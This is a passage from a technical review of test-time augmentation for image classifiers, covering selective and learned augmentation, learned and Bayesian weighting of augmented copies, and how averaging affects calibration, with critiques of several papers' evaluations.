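*Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions* (2022) goes further and estimates the strength of each transformation for each image, along with weights for blending the results. Its tests with random strengths show how much strength matters. On photographs of bird species, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81.71% without augmentation to 77.42% after rotation by a random amount and to 59.95% after a random change of saturation. The drop for saturation may be so large because the network relies on plumage colour. These tests don't show that estimated strengths beat ordinary crops. For evidence that they do, the paper relies on the loss predictor's advantage over simple policies,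 but the predictor did not beat those policies on undamaged ImageNet images.

### Making copies only for uncertain images

Averaging leaves most predicted labels unchanged, and it changed only about 4% of them in the skin-lesion study described earlier. *Efficient improvement of classification accuracy via selective test-time augmentation* (2023) therefore proposes making copies only when the classifier is uncertain about the original. Augmenting 10% of images cut the computation by 90% without losing accuracy on most datasets.

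The saving in predictions depends on the size of the policy. If a policy has M copies including the original, and a share q of images gets all of them, the average number of predictions per image is 1 + q(M − 1). With q = 0.1, a ten-copy policy averages 1.9 predictions per image, a saving of 81%, and a hundred-copy policy averages 10.9, a saving of 89%. This method can't correct images that the classifier gets confidently wrong, because they receive no extra copies.

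In *Intelligent Multi-View Test Time Augmentation*, Ozturk, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) found, for each class, the extra view on which the classifier was usually most certain. They used the view for the predicted class only when the classifier's uncertainty about the original image exceeded a threshold. Accuracy rose by 1.73 points on average. However, the extra views were real photographs or scans from other angles, which carry information that no transformation of the original could supply. The researchers also tried 11 thresholds on the test images and reported the best accuracy. Because the highest threshold switches the method off, the reported accuracy could not be lower than the baseline.

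### Learning which crops suit an image

In *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances*, Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2023) argue that the safe range of a transformation depends on the image. For example, turning a lemon green makes it look like a lime, while a yellow leaf turned green is still clearly a leaf. Their method, InstaAug, trains a small network that takes an image and assigns a probability to each of many possible crops. At test time, the user draws several crops from this distribution and averages the classifier's logits.

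Minimising the classifier's loss alone would lead the small network to favour the safest crop every time. The training objective therefore also rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, and adjusts the reward to keep entropy within a set range.

The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The researchers trained InstaAug with the ResNet-50 and applied it unchanged to the other two classifiers, the last of which is a type of vision transformer.

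| | Copies | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | XCiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1 | 80.43 | 69.73 | 86.34 |
| Random crops | 10 | 79.60 | 67.87 | 82.84 |
| AutoAugment, a training policy | 10 | 79.20 | 63.96 | 82.43 |
| InstaAug | 4 | 80.92 | 70.59 | 86.43 |
| InstaAug | 10 | 81.18 | 70.96 | 86.47 |

InstaAug helped all three, and the AutoAugment row is further evidence against reusing training policies. But the random crops are a suspiciously poor baseline. Ten random crops lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.83 points here but raised it by 1.11 points in Molchanov and colleagues' experiments, probably because the crops here were smaller. Miao and colleagues did not test ten-crop evaluation, which added 0.86 points to Molchanov and colleagues' ResNet-50, slightly more than the 0.75 points from ten InstaAug crops. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, but it leaves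 open whether learning the crops was worthwhile.

InstaAug may be more valuable in training than at test time. On photographs of food textures, a classifier trained with it reached 81.11% accuracy without test-time averaging, compared with 79.99% for one trained with random colour changes. Averaging then added only 0.24 points.

### Copies from an image generator

All these methods choose among ordinary edits. Bai and colleagues' method, 1S-DAug, instead generates new pictures from the test image. It first rotates, stretches or shifts the image slightly, then adds a lot of noise. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then produces a clean picture using the original as a guide.

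1S-DAug was tested mainly on few-shot classification, where a system must sort images into five new classes from one labelled example of each. A fixed network turns every image into a list of numbers, its features, and the system picks the class whose example has the most similar features. 1S-DAug averages the features of the original image and its generated copies, giving the original half the weight.

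On miniImageNet, a standard few-shot benchmark, three generated copies raised the accuracy of a system called FEAT from 63.31% to 69.25%. One generated copy raised it to 67.08%, while one copy made with ordinary edits lowered it to 57.89%. Copies generated without the original as a guide lowered it to 53.94%. One extra real photograph of the same class raised it to 77.99%, but finding one requires knowing the test image's class, so this is another oracle.

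Most of the gain did not come from copying the test image. In a separate experiment with a simpler system, ProtoNet, Bai and colleagues varied which images got three generated copies:

| Images with generated copies | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.01 |
| Test image only | 60.31 |
| Labelled examples only | 61.82 |
| Both | 64.94 |

Augmenting only the test image, the usual form of test-time augmentation, added 0.3 points, less than the margin of error of about 0.7. The researchers think the features match poorly when generated pictures are added to only the test image or only the labelled examples. An ordinary classifier has no labelled examples to augment at test time, so these results give little reason to expect the same gains there.

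*Learning from Random Subspace Exploration* (2025) makes unusual copies with less computation. It finds the directions in which the training images vary most and adds random noise to the test image along them. A further step trains a single model to reproduce the averaged predictions, so prediction again takes only one pass, but this loses the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

### Labels and computation

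A search needs labelled images that the final test does not reuse, or the measured gain will be too high.

| | Labelled images | Work done once | Work per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy search | 5,000 for CIFAR, 25,000 for ImageNet | About 1,000 predictions per labelled image | One prediction per copy, usually 5 to 100 |
| Loss predictor | The classifier's training set | 12 predictions per training image, including damaged versions, then training a small network | k predictions and a run of the small network |
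| Selective augmentation | None, if the user fixes the share of images | None | One prediction, plus the other copies if uncertain |
| InstaAug | The classifier's training set | Training a small network with the classifier fixed | 4 or 10 predictions and a run of the small network |
| 1S-DAug | The few-shot examples | None, with a ready-made generator | About 0.9 seconds per generated copy, or 0.23 with a faster sampler, on one graphics processor |

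## Learning how much each copy should count

A plain average counts a corner crop as much as the original image, even if the network misclassifies the crop far more often. Weighted averaging gives each copy its own weight, which can be zero. After finding that plain averaging can favour the wrong class, Shanmugam and colleagues learned the weights from labelled images.

### Two sets of weights

Let z_{m,c} be the logit for class c on copy m. Shanmugam and colleagues' simpler scheme uses one weight per copy, whatever the class:

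s_c = Σ_m θ_m z_{m,c}

Their larger scheme has a separate weight for each combination of copy and class:

s_c = Σ_m θ_{m,c} z_{m,c}

In both cases, softmax turns the scores s_c into probabilities. If every weight is 1/M, each score is the plain average of that class's logits. With per-class weights, crops could, for example, count toward the score for roses but not the score for bougainvillea.

To fit the weights, the researchers ran the unchanged classifier on every copy of the labelled images and used gradient descent to minimise cross-entropy (log-loss). After each update they set any negative weights to zero, so that each weight can be read as its copy's importance. The weights don't have to sum to one.

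With 30 copies and 1,000 classes, a per-copy scheme has 30 weights, and a per-class scheme, with a separate weight for each copy and class, has 30,000. For ImageNet, Shanmugam and colleagues used 20 labelled images per class to fit the weights and another five to choose between the schemes. The per-class scheme therefore had 30,000 weights to fit on 20,000 images. On the held-out images, per-copy weights did better for ImageNet and per-class weights did better for Flowers-102.

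The researchers attribute this to ImageNet's many classes and few labelled images per class. The number of images per class can't be the whole explanation, because Flowers-102 had only slightly more, about 30. Its ratio of images to per-class weights was also close to ImageNet's, with about 2,400 images for fitting 3,060 weights.

*Towards Principled Test-Time Augmentation*, an early draft of the work, gives better evidence that labels matter. It fitted both schemes on 40 ImageNet training images per class. Per-class weights did badly with large policies. With only the original and its mirror image, the per-class scheme needs 2,000 weights, and it raised accuracy by up to 0.6 points. Per-copy weights did no better than plain averaging on the same two images.

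### A copy that gets no weight

Suppose a network has to tell Egyptian cats from tabbies, and the policy consists of the original image, its mirror image and a 10% enlargement. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the gap between the two logits. The table gives invented gaps for four labelled photographs, where each gap is the true class's logit minus the other class's. A positive gap means a correct prediction.

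| | Original | Mirror image | Enlargement | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Photo 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Photo 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Photo 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Minimising the log-loss gives weights of about 0.51 for the original, 0.51 for the mirror image and zero for the enlargement. These weights correct the classification of photo 3 and lower the average log-loss from 0.61 to 0.47.

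To see why the enlargement gets nothing, take the probability that the weighted prediction gives to the wrong class: 0.12, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73 for the four photos. Gradient descent changes a copy's weight in proportion to the sum of its gaps, each multiplied by that probability. For the original, the sum is about zero, so its weight has settled. For the enlargement it is

0.12 × 2 + 0.12 × 2 − 0.27 × 3 − 0.73 × 1 = −1.06

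The next update would make the enlargement's weight negative, so the fitting procedure sets it to zero instead. The enlargement gives the correct class for photos 1 and 2, but the weighted prediction is already fairly confident on them, so they have little effect on the update.

### When learned weights beat a plain average

The clearest gain came on Flowers-102, where MobileNetV2 was 90.28% accurate on the original images, 90.47% with plain averaging over 30 copies, and 92.62% with learned weights for the copies.

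Some of that gain may come not from the copies but from per-class weights, which can favour some classes over others. Suppose the model gives rose a logit of 2.0 and mallow 2.1 on every copy of an image. If the weights sum to 1.1 for rose and 1.0 for mallow, the scores become 2.2 and 2.1, and the label changes from mallow to rose even though the logits were the same for every copy. A fair baseline would fit one multiplier per class using only the original image, but none of the paper's baselines does this.

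The labeled images used to fit the copies' weights could also be used to train the network itself. The last layer of the flower networks had been retrained on only 1,020 images, less than half as many. Retraining that layer on the extra images might have worked as well or better, without needing 30 predictions per test image.

Learned weights and plain averaging performed about equally well on ImageNet and STL-10. On ImageNet, each did better on two of the four networks.

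Shanmugam and colleagues report that their method beat the other baselines in 42 of 50 trials. The trials were five random subsamples of the test images for each of ten pairs of network and dataset, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent tests would be. The greedy policy search baseline was also limited to choosing three copies. The researchers tried more flexible schemes, including one that predicts the weights from each image, but these did worse than fixed weights in every experiment.

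Learned weights help more when the policy contains harmful transformations. In the early draft, one policy made 60 copies of each image by combining flips and crops with rotations of up to 3 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%. Plain averaging lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy on ImageNet by 6 points, while per-copy weights raised it by 1.2 points. A 6-point loss is surprisingly large for such mild changes, but the comparison shows that learned weights can protect against a bad policy.

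*Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence from conformal classifiers, which return a set of classes instead of one label. Each set is made large enough to contain the true class with a chosen probability, and smaller sets are more useful. The table gives the average number of classes per set for a ResNet-50 at 99% probability, using per-copy weights. iNaturalist contains photographs of 10,000 species, and CUB-Birds covers 200 kinds of bird.

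| | No averaging | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, flip and crop | 37.8 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| ImageNet, 12 transformations | 37.8 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| iNaturalist, flip and crop | 61.4 | 54.2 | 51.4 |
| iNaturalist, 12 transformations | 61.4 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| CUB-Birds, flip and crop | 15.3 | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| CUB-Birds, 12 transformations | 15.3 | 13.1 | 14.0 |

The 12 transformations include blurring, shearing and inverting the colours. On ImageNet, learned weights clearly helped with this mixed policy. But a plain average with only a flip and a crop did almost as well, with 31.7 classes per set against 31.2 for the learned weights. The differences on CUB-Birds are within the variation between random splits of the data.

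Learning weights is therefore most worthwhile when a user has spare labelled images and doesn't know which transformations are safe. For ordinary photographs and a standard set of flips and crops, a plain average is usually good enough. Per-copy weights need few labels. For the ImageNet results in the table, they were fitted on 5,000 images, or five per class. In the early draft, fitting took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor.

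### Using the weights to drop copies

A copy with zero weight doesn't need a prediction, so learned weights can reduce computation even when they don't improve accuracy. The 10% enlargements, which got zero weight on ImageNet, are 10 of the 30 copies in the standard policy, so dropping them cuts the number of predictions by a third. These enlargements also got zero weight on Flowers-102, and their predictions were the ones that most often differed from the same network's prediction on the original image.

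With the broader policy of 128 copies, only 37 kept any weight for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 20 did on Flowers-102. Dropping the rest avoids 71% of the predictions on ImageNet, but 37 copies are still more than the 20 left in the standard policy. In an earlier version of their paper, Shanmugam and colleagues found that the two policies gave similar accuracy with learned weights, so the larger one may not be worth the extra computation.

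The early draft also reports direct tests of smaller policies. In one method, weights were fitted for all 60 copies, then fitted again for only those with the largest weights. Policies of two to ten copies chosen this way beat the original prediction on all four networks. A greedy method that added one copy at a time sometimes lowered accuracy.

A transformation can get zero weight without being harmful. If two copies give nearly the same predictions, either can take the weight of both, and which one does may depend on small differences in the labelled images. In the 2025 experiments, blurring, reduced sharpness and shearing consistently got zero weight, and the researchers note that some of these copies may be redundant.

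### Weighting by the classifier's certainty

Entropy-based weighting, which Chun and colleagues use to favour copies on which the classifier is more certain, needs no labels. The entropy of a prediction over K classes is

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy H of the classifier's predicted probabilities for a copy is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely. A simple rule makes each copy's weight proportional to 1 − H/log K.

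In the first cat example, this rule gives the original a weight of 0.18, the mirror image 0.58 and the crop 0.24, which raises the combined probability of cat from 0.60 to 0.68. In the altered example, where the original gives fox a probability of 0.90, the rule gives the original a weight of 0.52. The combined prediction is fox, with a probability of 0.56, whereas plain averaging narrowly chose cat.

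Weighting each copy by the classifier's confidence works only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong. But it can be confidently wrong on copies unlike its training images, which is when good weights matter most. In Medeiros's tests on small medical images, a confidence-weighted average did little better than a plain one.

### Bayesian weights

Sherkatghanad, Abdar and colleagues (2024), in *BayTTA*, treat the choice of copies as a choice between statistical models. Each model is a logistic regression that predicts the true label, for example benign or malignant, from the classifier's outputs on some subset of the copies. With the original and six rotated copies, there are 127 possible subsets. The method scores a model by

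BIC = p log N − 2 log L

where p is the number of parameters, N is the number of data points, and L is the model's likelihood. It then averages the models' coefficients with weights proportional to exp(−BIC/2). For N = 660, an extra copy adds 6.5 to the first term, so it must raise log L by at least 3.25 to improve the score. If it raised log L by only 1, the model that includes it would get about a tenth of the weight of the model without it. To save time, the search extends only subsets that have scored well so far.

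Across five networks tested on skin, breast and chest images, this raised accuracy over plain averaging in 13 of 15 cases, with changes from −0.46 to +1.78 percentage points. The largest gains were on chest X-rays, where most of the networks were hardly useful. Pneumonia appears in 390 of the 624 test images, so always answering "pneumonia" would score 62.5%. MobileNetV2 averaged the same accuracy with Bayesian weights, up from 61.32% with plain averaging. A regression can produce such a gain by shifting the decision threshold, without finding better weights for the copies.

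Bayesian weighting did protect two stronger networks from harmful rotations. On chest X-rays, plain averaging lowered one network's accuracy from 87.76% to 83.71%, and Bayesian weighting restored it to 87.76%. Precision and recall also returned to their original values, so the method probably used only the original image. The other network's accuracy fell from 84.07% to 79.10% with plain averaging but rose to 85.04% with Bayesian weighting.

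It is unclear how far to trust the small gains. Fitting the regressions requires labelled images, but the paper describes no separate set for this, and its algorithm lists only test images as input. If the researchers fitted the regressions on the test labels, the results are too favourable. On the skin images, the gains over plain averaging were 0.13 to 1.05 points, or one to seven images out of 660.

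*Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes* uses a different Bayesian model, in which each label comes from one randomly chosen copy. The fitting procedure estimates how well each copy explains each label, then sets each copy's weight to its average share of the labels. The method is meant for data on which human annotators disagree, so it uses several labels per image when available.

With six kinds of copy, the learned weights raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.9% to 92.9% on a version of CIFAR-10 with several human labels per image, and from 78.3% to 79.8% on photographs of food. The copies were unusual because each one blended the test image with a training image or had part of one pasted in. The comparison omits accuracy on the original images, so it doesn't show whether this kind of averaging improved accuracy at all.

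### Weights for systems that return only probabilities

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial system or see its logits. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, simulated this situation with CT scans and weighted the probabilities instead of the logits. Their policy used six types of transformation at three strengths, giving 18 copies. They compared learning 18 weights, one per copy, with learning six, one per type of transformation. Their own method learns 18 weights and then blends the weighted average with the prediction on the original. It normally keeps the original's label unless the weighted average is clearly more confident.

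The weights were fitted on 1,838 labelled scans for blood clots in the lungs and 2,174 for bleeding in the skull. Learned weights improved calibration but did not make the system better at telling diseased scans from healthy ones. For lung clots, the AUC was 0.651 without averaging and 0.635 with one weight per copy. For bleeding, it stayed between about 0.94 and 0.96 with every method.

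## What averaging does to calibration

Averaging the predicted probabilities from several augmented copies of an image lowers a classifier's confidence whenever the copies disagree. This improves the calibration of an overconfident network but makes a well-calibrated one underconfident. Fitting a new temperature usually corrects the result, so the calibration error measured before that step is a poor guide to whether averaging was worthwhile.

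### Why confidence falls

Suppose the averaged prediction is cat. On each copy, the probability of cat is at most that copy's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, so the average probability of cat can't exceed the copies' average confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) states this inequality for deep ensembles, and it also applies to copies of one image. In the first cat example, the three copies had confidences of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60, a mean of 0.63, while the averaged prediction had a confidence of 0.60.

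Averaging logits can give a class a higher probability than it had on any single augmented copy. If the predictions for two copies are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.01, 0.49), averaging the probabilities leaves the first class at 0.50, but averaging the logits raises it to 0.78, because each of the other classes has a probability near zero on one of the copies.

An invented example shows how the lower confidence from averaging affects calibration. A network sorts 100 images into two classes by averaging its predicted probabilities for each original and its mirror image. It labels 80 originals and 80 mirror images correctly. It gets both versions right for 70 images, only one right for 20, and both wrong for 10. If its confidence is always 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated before averaging. After averaging, its confidence is still 0.80 on the 80 images where the versions agree, but 70 of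 those labels, or 87.5%, are right, so it is underconfident. On the other 20, both classes get 0.50, and a random choice is right half the time. If the network predicts the same labels but always with a confidence of 0.90, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points before averaging. Averaging reduces that gap to 2.5 points on the 80 images where the versions agree and removes it on the other 20.

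| | Correct | Mean confidence | Expected calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated network, original only | 80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Calibrated network, average | 80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | −0.46 |
| Overconfident network, original only | 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Overconfident network, average | 80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | −0.44 |

Averaging made the first network's calibration much worse and nearly corrected the second's. The log-likelihood improved for both because the averaged predictions separate 20 uncertain images from 80 more certain ones.

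Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a formula for the size of this effect with two classes. Let y be 1 if an image belongs to the first class and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of that class. Their score is

D(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

It is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For a plain average over M copies,

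D(average) = mean D of the copies − (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j E[(p_i − p_j)²]

In the example, the two versions' probabilities differ by 0.6 on a fifth of the images, so their mean squared difference is 0.072. The double sum counts this difference twice and M² is 4, so the calibrated network's score falls by 2 × 0.072 / 4 = 0.036, from 0 to −0.036.

If the predictions on all copies are calibrated and any two differ, their average must therefore be underconfident. But predictions on altered copies are often not calibrated. A network may be overconfident on crops or rotations it handles badly, and averaging can then cancel the overconfidence those copies introduced. The formula doesn't determine whether the average will be better calibrated than the prediction on the original image.

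Both outcomes occurred on the small medical images in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, though accuracy changed there too.

### Problems with expected calibration error

In the example, the calibrated network's average has a worse expected calibration error than its single prediction, although it has a better log-likelihood. A classifier can have an expected calibration error of zero and still be useless. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (Conde, Barros and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gives every image the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, when the three classes make up 50%, 25% and 25% of the data. It always predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so the error is zero. The wrong probabilities for the other two classes don't affect the error, because it is calculated using only the highest probability.

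In their experiments on CIFAR-100, histogram binning, a correction method that replaces each probability with the observed accuracy of its bin, had the lowest calibration error of all the methods, at 0.014. But its log-loss was 1.42, worse than the uncorrected network's 1.21.

More elaborate binning doesn't solve the problem. Ashukha and colleagues tried a variant that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and counts every class whose probability exceeds a threshold. The ranking of methods changed with the number of bins and with the threshold.

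They recommend the calibrated log-likelihood instead, which also worked best for greedy policy search. But it correlates strongly with accuracy (above 0.95 in their experiments), so a better score may come from more accurate predicted labels. Anyone using the raw probabilities still needs to check their calibration.

The same paper warns against comparing models by how well their confidence separates right from wrong predictions, as measured by AUC. Each model makes different mistakes, so each AUC is measured on a different detection task. Averaging also changes which predictions are wrong, so the warning applies to comparing one network with and without averaging. A more suitable measure is accuracy after discarding the same share of least confident predictions under each method.

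### Many copies or many networks

On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues compared test-time augmentation with deep ensembles of up to 50 separately trained ResNet-50 networks. They made the augmented copies of each image with the standard training transformations, a random resized crop and a possible flip. The table gives the negative calibrated log-likelihood, so lower is better. A single network with a central crop scored 0.938. In the last column, each network receives its own random copy of the image, so adding augmentation requires no extra predictions.

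| Predictions averaged | One network, random copies | Several networks, central crop | Several networks, random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

With 50 augmented copies of each image, the single network matched the score of ten independently trained networks. Its error fell from 23.86% to 21.06%, slightly above the ten networks' 20.90%. Using 50 copies requires five times as many predictions as using the ten networks, but only one network has to be trained.

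For the same number of predictions, separate networks did better than a single network with augmented copies of each image. The paper describes the augmented network as close to a deep ensemble of the same size. That is fair for 50 predictions, where augmentation achieved 89% of the ensemble's improvement, but it achieved 65% with ten predictions and only a third with five.

Test-time augmentation compared well with ways of building an ensemble that take less compute. Variational inference and the K-FAC Laplace approximation both draw many slightly different sets of weights around one trained solution. Averaging 50 such draws on central crops gave scores of 0.920 and 0.934, barely better than the single network. When each draw also received its own randomly augmented copy of the image, the scores were 0.805 and 0.809, no better than the copies achieved with a single set of weights.

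#### When the raw score pointed the other way

Augmentation improved the accuracy of large ImageNet ensembles, reducing error from 20.63% to 19.39% with 50 networks. However, it lowered their log-likelihood when Ashukha and colleagues left the temperature at 1, which was nearly optimal for central crops but poor for randomly augmented copies. Temperature scaling reversed the ranking. The negative log-likelihood was then 0.739 with augmentation and 0.788 without it, where lower is better.

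The researchers blame the severity of the random crops. A crop that keeps only 8% of the picture may not include the object, so low confidence on it is reasonable. But including it in the average presumably makes the final prediction underconfident. Less severe crops avoided the problem without any correction. The researchers still see a case for severe crops, because the predictions can be much better once the user has refitted the temperature.

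Even with temperature scaling, the score of the five-network ensemble worsened from 0.823 to 0.855. Five predictions are probably too few to average out the extra errors that random crops cause.

#### Slight harm on CIFAR

On the small CIFAR images, augmented copies helped single networks but did little for ensembles. The table lists negative calibrated log-likelihoods for ten predictions, except in the first column, which uses one prediction.

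| | One network, original | One network, 10 copies | Ten networks, original | Ten networks, one copy each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.223 | 0.174 | 0.148 | 0.152 |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| VGG, CIFAR-100 | 1.087 | 0.945 | 0.794 | 0.811 |

Accuracy could suffer as well. For an ensemble of 100 VGG networks on CIFAR-100, augmentation raised the error from 19.88% to 20.23%. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that crops of such small images vary too little to add much to an ensemble, whose networks already make different errors. Each network also has to classify a slightly harder image.

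### Refitting the temperature

A temperature that suits the original image is usually wrong for the average. The overconfident network in the example needs a temperature of 1.58 for its single predictions, which lowers its confidence from 0.90 to 0.80, but only 1.13 for its averaged predictions. Using 1.58 for the average would lower the confidence on the 80 agreed images to 0.80, although 87.5% of those labels are right. The calibration error of the average would then be 0.06, compared with 0.02 without scaling. The calibrated network needs no scaling for single predictions but a temperature of 0.71 for the average.

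The number of copies, M, matters for the same reason. If a policy draws its copies at random, the second term in Rahaman and Thiery's formula equals (1 − 1/M) times the mean squared difference between two copies. Two copies therefore cause half of the largest possible fall in the score, ten cause 90% and fifty cause 98%. Refitting the temperature matters much more when going from one copy to five than when going from 20 to 50. Changing the policy also calls for a new fit, because it changes the differences between copies.

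The user should fit the temperature to the averaged predictions. Wu and Gales show that averaging separately calibrated networks need not give a calibrated result, and Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature. In their experiments with small training sets, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this order could halve the calibration error of ordinary deep ensembles. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes an alternative that divides every member's logits by one shared temperature before averaging, but still fits that temperature to the averaged output. This alternative also works for augmented copies of an image, though it can change the predicted label.

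### Averaging designed for calibration

Conde and colleagues use the copies only to adjust confidence, and always keep the label predicted for the original. Their simpler method, V-ATTA, works as follows:

1. Make several copies with each type of transformation, and average the logits within each type.
2. Multiply each type's average by a learned weight, add the results and apply softmax. Call the resulting probabilities q.
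3. Blend q with the original prediction p₀:

p = (1 − ω)p₀ + ωq

The blending weight ω starts at a learned upper limit. If the blend would change the label, the method lowers ω in steps of 0.01 until the original label returns, which always happens because the prediction at ω = 0 is p₀.

In the first cat example, the original gave cat 0.40 and fox 0.50. If q is the plain average, with 0.60 for cat and 0.32 for fox, ω can be at most 0.26. At that limit, the blend gives both classes about 0.45, with fox very slightly ahead. The method lowers confidence in the wrong answer but can't change the answer to cat, as plain averaging would have.

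A second version, M-ATTA, learns a weight for every combination of transformation type and class. The researchers tested both versions on a ResNet-50 with flips, crops and changes in brightness and contrast. They fitted the weights on 1,000 labelled images and used the same images to choose among eight policies. AID is a collection of aerial photographs. Lower values are better throughout.

| | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 Brier | CIFAR-100 calibration error | AID Brier | AID calibration error |
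|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.093 | 0.037 | 0.406 | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.377 | 0.024 | 0.107 | 0.030 |
| Histogram binning | 0.097 | 0.011 | 0.391 | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| V-ATTA | 0.079 | 0.013 | 0.358 | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| M-ATTA | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.373 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.023 |

V-ATTA had a better Brier score than temperature scaling on all three datasets, by a wide margin on the aerial photographs. Temperature scaling did about as well on calibration error for the CIFAR images, and it needs only one prediction per image.

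The comparison lacks the most obvious alternative, a plain average followed by temperature scaling. That baseline would also use the information in the augmented copies, and it could raise accuracy. The results therefore show that the copies help estimate confidence, but not that the special blending rule is necessary.

M-ATTA's extra weights caused some overfitting. On CIFAR-100, it did better than V-ATTA on the images used for fitting but worse on the test images. M-ATTA overtook V-ATTA on CIFAR-10 with roughly 2,500 to 4,000 labelled images for fitting, but it never did so on CIFAR-100, where it has ten times as many weights.

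Conde and colleagues also tested the fitted methods on images unlike those used for fitting. On aerial photographs from another collection, calibration error was 0.306 without correction, 0.200 with temperature scaling and 0.190 with V-ATTA. An error of 0.190 is still too large for anyone to rely on the stated probabilities.

#### Results on CT scans

Le and colleagues included an adapted V-ATTA in their tests on CT scans. The table gives expected calibration errors, averaged over three training runs.

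| | Clots in the lungs | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Plain average | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Highest probability for each class | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| One weight per copy | 0.159 | 0.043 |
| V-ATTA | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| Le and colleagues' method | 0.109 | 0.029 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.032 |
| Three separately trained networks | 0.224 | 0.031 |

Plain averaging reduced the large error and slightly increased the small one. The increase was well within the variation between runs, and the Brier score for bleeding improved from 0.081 to 0.079. Taking the highest probability among the copies, instead of the average, made the system much more overconfident.

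For bleeding, temperature scaling did almost as well as the best method, using only one prediction instead of 19. For lung clots, it didn't help at all. One possible reason is that, with two classes, a temperature can only move probabilities towards or away from 0.5. It can't correct a system that consistently overestimates the risk of disease, whereas changing the weights of the copies might. For clots, the difference between the two best methods is smaller than the variation between runs.

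### Training methods that make networks cautious

How a network was trained affects whether it has any overconfidence for averaging to remove. Mixup, a common training method, and label smoothing both make a network less confident. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged but moves some of the target probability from the true class to the others.

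Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, tested mixup on ensembles of four WideResNets:

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 calibration error (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.66 | 0.78 | 82.7 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 97.11 | 6.15 | 83.90 | 9.42 |
| Mixup for selected classes | 96.95 | 1.92 | 83.68 | 5.22 |
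| AugMix | 97.39 | 0.59 | 84.15 | 5.13 |

Mixup improved accuracy but made the ensembles severely underconfident. The individual networks were already underconfident, and averaging their predictions lowered confidence further. Strong label smoothing had a similar effect. The problem was much smaller on ImageNet, where mixup raised the calibration error of a related type of ensemble only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

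AugMix alters the images without softening the labels, and Wen and colleagues conclude that it combines safely with ensembles. Their CIFAR-10 result supports this, but on CIFAR-100 the deep ensemble's calibration error more than doubled.

Their remedy is to apply mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident, as measured on held-out images after each pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, one type of ensemble used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, and for cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The remedy removed most of the damage to calibration on CIFAR-10 and a little over half of it on CIFAR-100.

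Ordinary mixup improved calibration on corrupted images, reducing the deep ensemble's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 9.8% to 8.0%. Networks tend to become overconfident as images get worse, and mixup offset some of that by lowering the ensemble's confidence.

These experiments average predictions over networks, not over copies of an image. The same inequality applies in both cases, so test-time augmentation should also make a mixup-trained network less confident. The effect is probably smaller, since one network's predictions on copies of an image usually differ less than the predictions of different networks.

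### Recent vision models

Much of the older case for averaging as a calibration method rests on the now doubtful assumption that networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation vision models tend to be underconfident on ordinary test images. As the test data moved further from the training data, both their accuracy and their calibration error fell. This would be expected if their accuracy started above their stated confidence and fell toward it.

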